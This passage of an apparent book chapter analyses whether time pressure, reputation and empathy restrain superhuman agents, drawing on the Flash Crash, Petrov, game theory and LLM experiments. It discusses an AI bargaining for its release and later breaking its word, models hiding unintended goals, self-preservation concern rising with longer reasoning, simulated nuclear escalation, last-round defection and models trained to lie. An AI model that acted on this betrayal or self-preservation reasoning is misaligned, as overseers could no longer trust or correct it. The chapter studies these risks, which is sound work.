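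At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, which gave other traders a moment to respond. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The fund's program was no better at judging the market than before, and it kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or for a disaster they hadn't heard about. Each firm had good reason to pause, but so many withdrew or cut back that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The five-second stop had applied to all E-Mini traders at once, whereas a firm that stopped alone left the others to trade with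 fewer buyers and sellers.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of individual E-Mini trades from the 2010 Flash Crash and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Their speed alone did not cause the crash, and it did not help them stop it.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues (2011) credited the five-second stop with giving electronic buyers time to place orders. It doubted that five seconds would be long enough if real news had caused the fall, because senior staff might then have to review their systems and restart them by hand. How long a pause should last therefore depends on who needs to use it. In five seconds, a system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could do the equivalent of 83 minutes of human thinking, while its human supervisor could barely read a headline.

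### Do market brakes work?

After the crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The committee pointed out that a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, and that trading stayed closed even if buyers came back at once. It recommended adding price limits that would let trading continue within a set range. The crash had not triggered the existing market-wide halts, called circuit breakers. The committee thought halts of an hour or more were too long for electronic markets and might add to uncertainty. The current rules stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent before 3:25 p.m., according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

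Some exchanges have also added speed bumps, which briefly delay incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second so that it can update its prices before faster traders take advantage of old ones. The delay is meant to reduce the advantage of being fastest, and is too short to give people time to think.

The evidence on halts is mixed. They stopped the whole US market four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after the market reopened, but that the halts increased purchases of the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall. Research by WFE, the exchanges' own industry association, also found that prices settled after the halts.

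Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect and reports that market data support the model's predictions. But *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), a study of automatic trading interruptions, found that activity slowed as prices neared the limit, whether or not traders knew where the limit was. Chinese authorities suspended their circuit breakers after four days in 2016, and BloombergQuint's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?* notes that they were blamed for panic selling.

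These results suggest that a shared pause can help, but its design matters a lot. The same problem could arise with powerful AI systems. If governments promised to halt all gene-drive releases as soon as one went wrong, a system that expected the halt might rush to release its own mosquitoes first.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the alarm was false. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he recalled being "only 50/50" at the time. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he broke his instructions by not passing the warning on, and nobody would have objected if he had reported it.

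Petrov's role was probably smaller than the popular story suggests. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, 2020), a sceptical Russian account, cites an interview in which he says he rang his superiors after two minutes to tell them the computer had failed. It also points out that a higher command centre would have checked the alarm against other sensors, and that only the country's leaders could order a launch. Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on striking back after an attack had landed, so it is even less likely that his report alone could have started a war.

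Petrov's hesitation was still useful, because he compared the alarm with what else he knew. The satellite system was new, and he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A machine could make the same comparison in an instant. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A machine that ignored this would be dangerous whether it decided quickly or slowly. Waiting provides evidence that the calculation can't, because any missiles would arrive within half an hour.

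A single case like Petrov's can show that treating an alarm as certain may be a mistake, but not how often hesitation helps. People tell his story because the alarm was false. If it had been real, his doubts would have left his commanders less warning time, and survivors might have cited him as an argument for automatic systems.

### When more thinking makes a model worse

Researchers can vary how long a language model reasons about the same question. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning would make models less accurate. One question asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost all such questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. The models'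 reasoning often included the simple answer partway through and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. The model determined how long it reasoned, so confusion may have caused the longer answers. When the team set the amount of reasoning instead, R1 showed no such collapse. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as it reasoned longer in both versions, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

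The effect also depended on the model and the task. When the distractions were pieces of code, OpenAI's o3 did better with a larger reasoning budget. When models had to predict grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on misleading clues, but giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this. Performance on standard arithmetic tests did not decline. On questions about AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, so extra thought can also change which values a model expresses.

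Gema and colleagues chose tasks that would expose failures, and the models they tested date from 2025. More computation usually helps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites studies in which repeated attempts and a better division of effort greatly improved reasoning, sometimes enough for a small model to beat a much larger one. But *s1* (2025) found that the methods it tested eventually stopped improving or ran out of room for more text. Similarly, Hägele's work on the "hot mess" of AI errors found that longer attempts at a question were less consistent but about as accurate.

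Thinking for too long can lead to mistakes, so a superhuman agent has a reason to learn when to stop. Human slowness forces people to stop early, which may sometimes spare them these mistakes, but an agent that can choose how long to think doesn't need to be slow to avoid them.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players moved at the same time, choosing from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the moves on a scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the moves, not the scores.

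Nine games had no stated deadline. The other twelve had a deadline that the players knew about, though in half of these one side won outright well before it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game limited to 12 turns, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

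All six of GPT-5.2's wins in its twelve games came in games with deadlines, which would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time if deadlines made no difference. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the two. Claude escalated to about the same high level with and without a deadline, so any effect of deadlines varies between models. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, but both times it had chosen a lesser attack or warning, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum.

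These deadlines limited the number of turns, so they did not test whether the models decided worse with less time to think. A losing player near the last turn has little to gain by waiting, however fast it can reason. The same would be true of a superhuman agent that expected a rival to shut it down tomorrow.

The open-ended games suggest that restraint doesn't always work. GPT-5.2 tended to signal restraint and then follow through, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Still, winning a simulated crisis by threatening nuclear war is a poor measure of whether a decision was good for the people in either country.

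### The price of delay

Waiting harms people when the act is good. Suppose a good release would end malaria at once, and its 100 units represent 20 years without the disease, or 5 units a year. At 70 percent confidence, the information from a perfect trial is worth 45 units, and each year of delay loses 3.5 units on average. If delay were the trial's only drawback, the system could wait almost 13 years for the result before releasing at once would have been the better choice. At the 2024 rate, nearly eight million people would die of malaria during that wait, and if the release was good, releasing it at once would have saved them.

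At 99 percent confidence, the information is worth only 1.5 units and a year's delay loses about 5, so the longest worthwhile wait is less than four months. The size of the possible harm matters just as much. If a bad release would do 15 units of harm instead of 150, even a system only 70 percent confident should wait no more than about 15 months. A rule of always waiting a decade would be unjustified in both cases.

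Waiting also carries the risk that a rival will release its own mosquitoes while the system runs its trial. How much this matters depends on the system's goals. In the earlier example, where running the trial loses 10 units, assume the rival's drive is just as likely to be good. If the system cares only about the outcome for everyone, it gains little by hurrying, because a rash release by the rival is no worse than a rash release of its own. Waiting is still better unless the rival has more than a 78 percent chance of going first. If the system gains only from its own releases, and loses nothing when the rival's go wrong, it should stop waiting once that chance passes 50 percent.

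Two such systems can push each other into releasing early. Each might prefer that both wait for the trial, but a system that waits alone may get nothing. Being naturally slow would not help either one, because the slower system would lose. They would need a pause that applies to both, like the futures exchange's stop, which held back every E-Mini trader for the same five seconds.

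## Does reputation constrain an agent that is stronger than its partners?

The futures exchange could stop every trader because it ran the market. People who make agreements usually have no such power over each other, and a lawsuit takes more time and money than most promises are worth, so they rely on reputation. A builder who disappears with a deposit loses later customers once the neighbours hear about it. This restrains the builder only if people find out what happened and can hire someone else, and if the builder needs the work. Any of these conditions could fail when the builder is a superhuman agent.

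Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study this problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners who play once will both inform and serve three years each, instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent.

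Now suppose the same two players face this choice again and again. Each stays silent until the other informs, and from then on always informs. A player who betrays the other gains 1 in that round and then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets −3 where it would have had −2. With a discount factor of δ, the later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which equals δ / (1 − δ). Staying silent is therefore better when

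δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2

At a discount factor of 0.9, a betrayal that gains 1 now loses 9 later. The threshold is the same against a more forgiving partner who plays tit for tat, which means starting with silence and then copying the other player's last move. A player who informs once and then returns to silence gains 1, but loses 2 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. This leaves the player worse off if the discount factor is above 0.5.

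### Outgrowing the partner

This calculation assumes that the partner can always retaliate. Suppose instead that after each round there is a chance h that the agent becomes too strong for its partner to punish. From then on it can take what it wants, however it behaved before. A betrayal today therefore leads to a loss t rounds from now only if the partner still has the power to punish, which has a probability of (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>. The condition for cooperation becomes

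(1 − h) × δ ≥ 1/2

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 meets this condition as long as h is below about 44 percent. A selfish agent that expects to outgrow people fairly soon can still have a good reason to behave well now. The limit on h is much lower when the agent has more to gain from betrayal. If one betrayal gains ten times as much as each round of punishment takes away, (1 − h) × δ has to be at least 10/11, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 cooperates only if h is below about 4 percent.

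Once the agent is too strong for its partner to punish, nothing in this calculation restrains it. If h is 5 percent, the chance that the partner can still punish the agent is 36 percent after 20 rounds and 8 percent after 50. A perfect record from before the agent became too strong is therefore weak evidence of what it will do afterward.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both players know when the agent will become immune to punishment than when the date is uncertain. If they know it will happen after round 20, nothing deters betrayal in round 20. Both then expect betrayal in that round whatever happens in round 19, so nothing deters betrayal in round 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

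### Helping strangers

Reputation can also work between agents who never meet twice. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998 as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which selfish agents who refuse to help cannot take over. If help costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and q is the probability of knowing another agent's record, then helping pays when

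q × b > c, which means q > c / b

Suppose the malaria system loses 1 unit by sharing its forecasts with a neighbouring country, and governments reward helpful systems with access to field sites worth 4 units. The system gains from sharing if the chance that governments know its record is above 25 percent. If it could learn nine-tenths of the same things from satellite images, the access would be worth only 0.4 units, and it would do better not to share even if governments were certain to know its record. A more capable system may also be better at hiding what it did, which makes governments less likely to know its record. Greater ability can therefore make reputation a weaker constraint even if the system never becomes strong enough to overpower anyone.

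Vallinder and Hughes also note that cheats can prosper again if some agents help everybody. Stable norms therefore let an agent refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without damaging its own. Much then depends on who counts as having a bad reputation, or any reputation at all.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

David Hume argued that people would owe no justice to creatures too weak to retaliate. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but that the creatures could have no rights or property. In his view, rules about property and promises exist because they are useful to parties who are roughly equal, and they would have no use between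 such unequal parties.

If people are the weaker creatures, then on Hume's account a superhuman agent would owe them gentleness but would not have to honour its contracts with them. Their only protection would be its gentleness, which Hume traces to the sympathy that people naturally feel. An agent without compassion would have no motive to be gentle.

Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. He also observed that men acting together were strong enough to subjugate women, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance. The second example suggests that people might have more influence over several superhuman agents that disagreed with each other than over a single one.

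Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion about justice. MacIntyre, for instance, thinks generosity towards those who can give nothing back is one of the virtues people most need. But even if Hume is wrong about what the strong owe the weak, the strong won't necessarily fulfil those obligations.

### Honour as a shortcut

People sometimes keep promises even to those who can no longer help or harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this as an evolutionary shortcut. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, so natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep exactly the promises that mattered for their reputation. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same shortcut. As with curiosity, a capable AI could get the benefits without the emotion, by keeping its promises when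 that served its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour is unreliable where power is very unequal. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and many people who rose to power betrayed their backers. In terms of the game, the colonists believed they were playing the last round. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some colonists mostly kept their treaties and that many rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters. People therefore sometimes keep their word to those who can no longer punish them, but the weaker side cannot count on it.

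They apply this to an imagined bargain. An AI laboratory knows that a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI. The AI offers to stop the rival and leave humanity a good share of the universe if the laboratory lets it grow into a superintelligence. Both sides would gain, and the AI might even be able to bind itself to the deal. But the laboratory can't tell an AI that will keep its word from one that won't, or from one that mistakenly believes it will.

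The laboratory is like someone buying a used car. A buyer who values a working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing should pay $8,000 only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but the laboratory could not tell whether the tools were genuine.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence has an incentive to keep a promise made to secure its release only if people can recognise the AIs that would break their word and would refuse to release them. A laboratory facing certain destruction might have reason to accept even a small chance that the AI will keep its word, but in their view this desperation would remove the incentive. If the laboratory would have released any AI at all, the superintelligence could look back and see that its intention to keep the promise had made no difference to its release.

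Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if training has made them talk like honourable people. They expect this to fail once the AIs become much more capable, and point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. This is a prediction about how values change during development, which the game theory doesn't establish. If an AI did come to value its promises for their own sake, and kept that value, its partners' power to punish it would no longer matter.

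### Commitments that others can see

The economist Robert Frank explains honour differently. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argues that emotions such as guilt are useful partly because other people can detect them. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat, even in secret, makes a valuable business partner. If blushing and tone of voice reveal this to others, honest people get chosen for ventures that depend on trust, and so are rewarded before any temptation to cheat arises.

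Suppose an honest partner earns 2 units from a venture, while a cheat earns 5 if the deception works and nothing if the others see through it and refuse to take part. Honesty earns more on average if the others see through more than 60 percent of cheats.

If Frank is right, calculation can't fully replace honour, because careful partners want to avoid an agent that keeps its promises only when it profits. Bostrom describes how an artificial agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it could solve this problem by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting others verify the change. This would be an exception to agents' general tendency to preserve their goals.

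Both solutions require partners who can see the agent's motives. People can read each other's faces to some extent because nobody fully controls their own. An AI may be able to produce expressions of guilt or loyalty at will. Superhuman agents might be able to inspect each other's code and so have good reason to become trustworthy to one another. People who can't inspect the code would benefit only if the agent's new goal also covered its promises to them.

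### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this kind of trust. It studies programs that read each other's source code and then play a prisoner's dilemma once, in which each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by informing on the other.

The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, and cooperates only if it is. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect even against a copy that differs only by a harmless comment. Each program could instead run the other to see what it does, but the first would then simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

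Barasz and colleagues use a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the rules of proof are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with one that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

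1. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
4. There is therefore a proof of P. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

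The two FairBots can cooperate without sharing any code, even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also cooperate when their proof search is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have since confirmed this kind of cooperation with a computer proof checker.

People can't use this method with a superintelligence. FairBot has to read the other player's code and prove what it will do, and nobody can do this with the billions of numbers that make up a large AI model. The laboratory in the bargain would have the even harder task of predicting the decisions of the superintelligence the model would later become. Yudkowsky and Soares say that proof stands in here for reasoning in general, and that they don't expect real AIs to run on proofs. But other kinds of reasoning would also require an understanding of the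 AI that people lack.

The mathematics also suggests that a partner who cooperates without checking might be exploited. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, giving up a gain it could safely take by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and itself but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. People who would release an AI whatever its intentions are like the unconditional cooperator.

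Agents that can't prove anything about each other might still cooperate because they know they think alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave language models scores for how similar another agent was to them. High scores could lead to cooperation, although models differed drastically in how they responded. When the models judged another model's reasoning themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. This kind of cooperation would help AI systems make deals with each other, but it might exclude people.

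### Other powerful agents as an audience

A superhuman agent that had nothing to fear from people might still want other powerful agents to trust it. Suppose it would gain 10 units once by breaking a promise to humanity, and 2 units in every later round by cooperating with these other agents. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future cooperation is worth 18 units. The agent should keep the promise if it thinks there is more than a 56 percent chance that breaking it would end that cooperation for good.

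Betraying people would damage the agent's reputation only if its audience saw the betrayal as a warning about how the agent would treat them, and they might not. Colonial powers kept making treaties with each other after breaking their treaties with Native Americans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent that keeps deals only with those who can check on it to a car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. A mechanic who knew this could keep buying from him. An audience protects people much better if it includes agents that care about people, or weaker agents that fear being betrayed next.

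### Giving the stronger party something to lose

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) that calculations like these leave out much of the value of trust, which he defines as willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects others to behave well. Societies grow rich through cooperation, but it exposes each partner to exploitation by the others. An agent that maximises a narrow measure of its own reward will exploit partners who trust it, and if many agents do this, people stop cooperating in other matters too.

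Trust also makes planning simpler. A driver can go through a green light without calculating what every other driver might do. If villagers trusted the malaria system, it could use their reports of illness directly. Villagers who distrusted it might hide cases or destroy its mosquito traps. A superhuman agent could plan for more of these reactions than a person could, but it would do better not to provoke them. It therefore has a reason to be trustworthy as long as it works among people and needs their help.

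Kuipers's earlier article *How Can We Trust a Robot?* argues that society will exclude robots that don't follow its norms. It adds that, for now, only the robots' designers, manufacturers and owners would care about being excluded. Reputation therefore constrains today's systems mostly through the companies behind them. A company whose AI cheated customers would lose business and try to retrain or withdraw the AI. This constraint fails if the company can no longer do either.

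In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them. An AI without these rights may have reason to attack first, because people can switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from theirs. The rights would let it gain from a long series of small trades with people, giving both sides more to lose from conflict.

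Suppose that an AI in the repeated game has rights worth 2 units a round and loses them if it betrays its partner. Each later round of punishment then takes away 3 units instead of 1, and the minimum value of (1 − h) × δ needed for cooperation falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Rights would sustain cooperation under worse conditions, but they would not bind an agent too strong for any court to punish. Property might also help an AI become that strong sooner, which would raise h.

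The weaker party also has to keep its word. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that developers who want to make deals with AI systems need to give those systems reason to believe them. Researchers often test models in invented situations, so a model may mistake a real offer for another test. Finnveden suggests, among other things, that a company reserve a special phrase for true statements. Suppose a model has goals its developers didn't intend. It could gain 3 units by hiding those goals, or 10 units by revealing them if the developers paid what they had promised. It should reveal its goals only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 30 percent.

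Yudkowsky and Soares also think people should keep their promises to AIs, although they advise against deals that depend on a superintelligence keeping its promises. In mid-2024, some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 that they had no intention of paying, because this sometimes produced more thorough answers. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wrong whether or not ChatGPT is conscious.

The case for being honest with AIs is strongest while people can still punish or reward them. An AI too strong to punish doesn't need to believe people's promises, but a weaker one that believes them might accept payment for revealing a problem while developers can still fix it.

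### Experiments with language models

Researchers have had language models play games with each other to test whether they respond to reputation. In the experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, twelve copies of a model played twelve rounds. In each round, a donor chose how much to give to a recipient, who received twice that amount. No pair met again, but donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and how one or two earlier partners in the chain had behaved. The six richest agents then passed to the next generation, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice. The experiment ran for ten generations.

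Donations rose over the generations in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in groups of GPT-4o and changed little in groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's donations rose in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of at least 50 percent of its resources in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. When donors could also spend resources to punish recipients, Gemini did so in 14 percent of encounters and ended up poorer, while Claude hardly ever did and ended up somewhat richer.

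Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that some models trained to reason at length were worse at cooperating. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. When all seven shared one pool, each token put in earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only about 0.23 to the contributor. The agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

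Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69 percent of its decisions counted as free riding, defined as contributing a quarter of its tokens or less. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed 11.1 at its medium setting, and none of its decisions counted as free riding.

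These agents had little chance to build a reputation, because the experimenters changed everyone's name in every round. An agent could see that someone had cheated but couldn't recognise the cheat later. Selfish agents should contribute less under these conditions, so the result may show that reasoning models are better at detecting when reputation doesn't matter.

An experiment with gossip supports this reading. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents to pursue their own interests in a donation game that had no fixed end and never paired the same two agents twice. Without gossip, four reasoning models never donated. When recipients could send everyone a message about how the donor had behaved, the same models donated in 69 to 100 percent of rounds. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to donate even with gossip. Some ordinary chat models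 donated whether or not it served their interests.

The agents also dealt fairly well with liars. When two agents never donated, praised each other and spread false complaints about the rest, most groups compared the gossip with their own experience and ended up better off than the liars. The averages come from only five runs per model, and the results for two of the reasoning models varied widely between runs. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that the models already knew how to reason about other people from their training. The experiment therefore shows what gossip adds for agents with that knowledge, but it doesn't show that any capable agent would discover the value of a good reputation by itself.

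Reputation did worse than other ways of supporting cooperation in a direct comparison. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are the prison terms above with 4 added to each, so cooperation still needs a discount factor of at least 1/2. In the repeated games, the chance of another round acts as the discount factor, and it was 0.8, well above 1/2. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved across all four games, first with every model equally common and then after a simulation in which more successful models replaced the others.

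| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no support | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent record | 32% | not measured |
| New partners, with a longer chain of records | 23% | not measured |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that tie payments to actions | 80% | 100% |

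In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can support full cooperation. In practice, the models had trouble using records of what strangers had done, and more information made them cooperate less. Under reputation, they also cooperated slightly more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Contracts and mediators worked best, but both need an enforcer, and an agent stronger than every enforcer could ignore a contract as easily as a bad reputation.

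*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the results of all these experiments follow largely from payoffs the experimenter chose, and that models probably recognise the games from their training data. The agents are also roughly equal in power, so none of the games tests what happens when one becomes more powerful than the rest.

The last round of a game comes closest to testing whether reputation constrains a stronger agent, since nobody can retaliate after it. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Before the game, the models read that their partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, they saw a picture of the partner's face showing joy, regret, anger or no emotion.

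Newer reasoning models cooperated in 62 percent of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and in 42 percent with those who had a bad one. The partner's behaviour mattered far more, as the models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with a generous partner and in 18 percent with an exploitative one. The partners' facial expressions had no overall effect on these models, although they had influenced older ones. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models use emotion mainly when other evidence is unclear or contradictory. If so, a display of feeling would do little to win the trust of an agent that already had a long record of its partner's behaviour.

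In the last round against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated, although defecting would have earned Claude 7 points instead of 5 with no chance of punishment. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. Capable models can therefore behave in opposite ways when their own reputation stops mattering. Claude's choice fits the view that a model can learn something like honour from people, but it also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that weaker AIs will keep deals that a superintelligence would break. The temptation was also only two points in a game, which is very small compared with control over the future.

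## Does empathy make decisions better?

An agent too strong for anyone to punish might still treat people well out of the sympathy Hume described. But sympathy combines several abilities, and a good decision may need only some of them.

A doctor giving bad news might need cognitive empathy to notice that the patient is too frightened to take in the instructions, and compassion to stay and explain them again. Sharing the patient's fear seems to add nothing, and could make the explanation worse. But perhaps people can't understand or care about a feeling unless they can share it. The best evidence on whether they can comes from studies of people who lack some of these abilities.

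### Patients who could reason but not decide

The neurologist Antonio Damasio is the best-known defender of the view that reasoning without emotion goes wrong. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had been successful in business until surgeons removed a brain tumour along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list sensible solutions to social problems. But he lost his job, put his savings into bad ventures and went bankrupt. He could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents. He also showed no distress when he told his own story.

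Damasio argues that Elliot had to consider every option because he lacked somatic markers, the bodily feelings that people attach to the results of past choices. These feelings rule out bad options before deliberation begins, much like the vicarious selectors in Heylighen's account.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 of play money and turn over 100 cards, taking each one from any of four decks. Every card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. Penalties total $1,250 per ten cards in the $100 decks and $250 in the $50 decks, so players lose an average of $25 a card on the $100 decks and gain $25 a card on the $50 decks.

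Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, kept choosing the decks that lost money. In a 1997 study, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients never showed this response, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

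Critics have offered simpler explanations. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more precise questions and found that most knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing well, so unconscious feelings may not have been guiding them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may have had trouble unlearning a first impression.

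Even if Damasio is right about people, a program could play this game well by recording the average result from each deck. Its averages might be misleading at first. If each card had a one in ten chance of carrying a penalty, the program would have a 35 percent chance of drawing ten cards without a penalty. A feeling learned from the same ten cards would be misleading too.

The markers in this game also concern only the player's own money. A study of moral dilemmas by Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) is more relevant to empathy. Six patients with similar damage were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by pushing somebody in front of a train. Hare's archangel might also approve, so whether the patients decided worse depends on which moral theory is right.

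### Knowing without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of remorse, superficial charm and impulsive behaviour. James Blair and colleagues found in 1996 that psychopathic offenders were about as good as other offenders at working out what characters in stories thought and meant. In a later study, psychopathic offenders reacted less than other offenders to pictures of people in distress, but reacted normally to threatening pictures. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

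Later studies complicate this a little, because psychopathic offenders seem able to empathise deliberately when they have a reason to. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) found that offenders with more psychopathic traits were less likely to take another person's perspective automatically, although they could do it on purpose. In a brain-imaging study, Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found weaker responses to other people's pain and pleasure in psychopathic offenders, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to try to empathise.

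These findings show that understanding other people doesn't guarantee concern for them. They provide less evidence about whether the lack of concern harms the psychopaths' own decisions. Psychopathic offenders are more likely than other offenders to return to prison, but they also tend to be impulsive and slow to learn from punishment, and either trait could explain their higher rate of return.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes training language models towards psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. In a task with three chances to tell a deceptive lie, the original models lied about 1.03 times on average, the psychopathic ones 1.53 times, and the narcissistic ones 1.62 times, the highest average. Among human volunteers too, lying was most strongly associated with narcissism. If narcissism is linked to deception at least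 as closely as psychopathy is, a lack of concern for others may be only one of several causes of deception.

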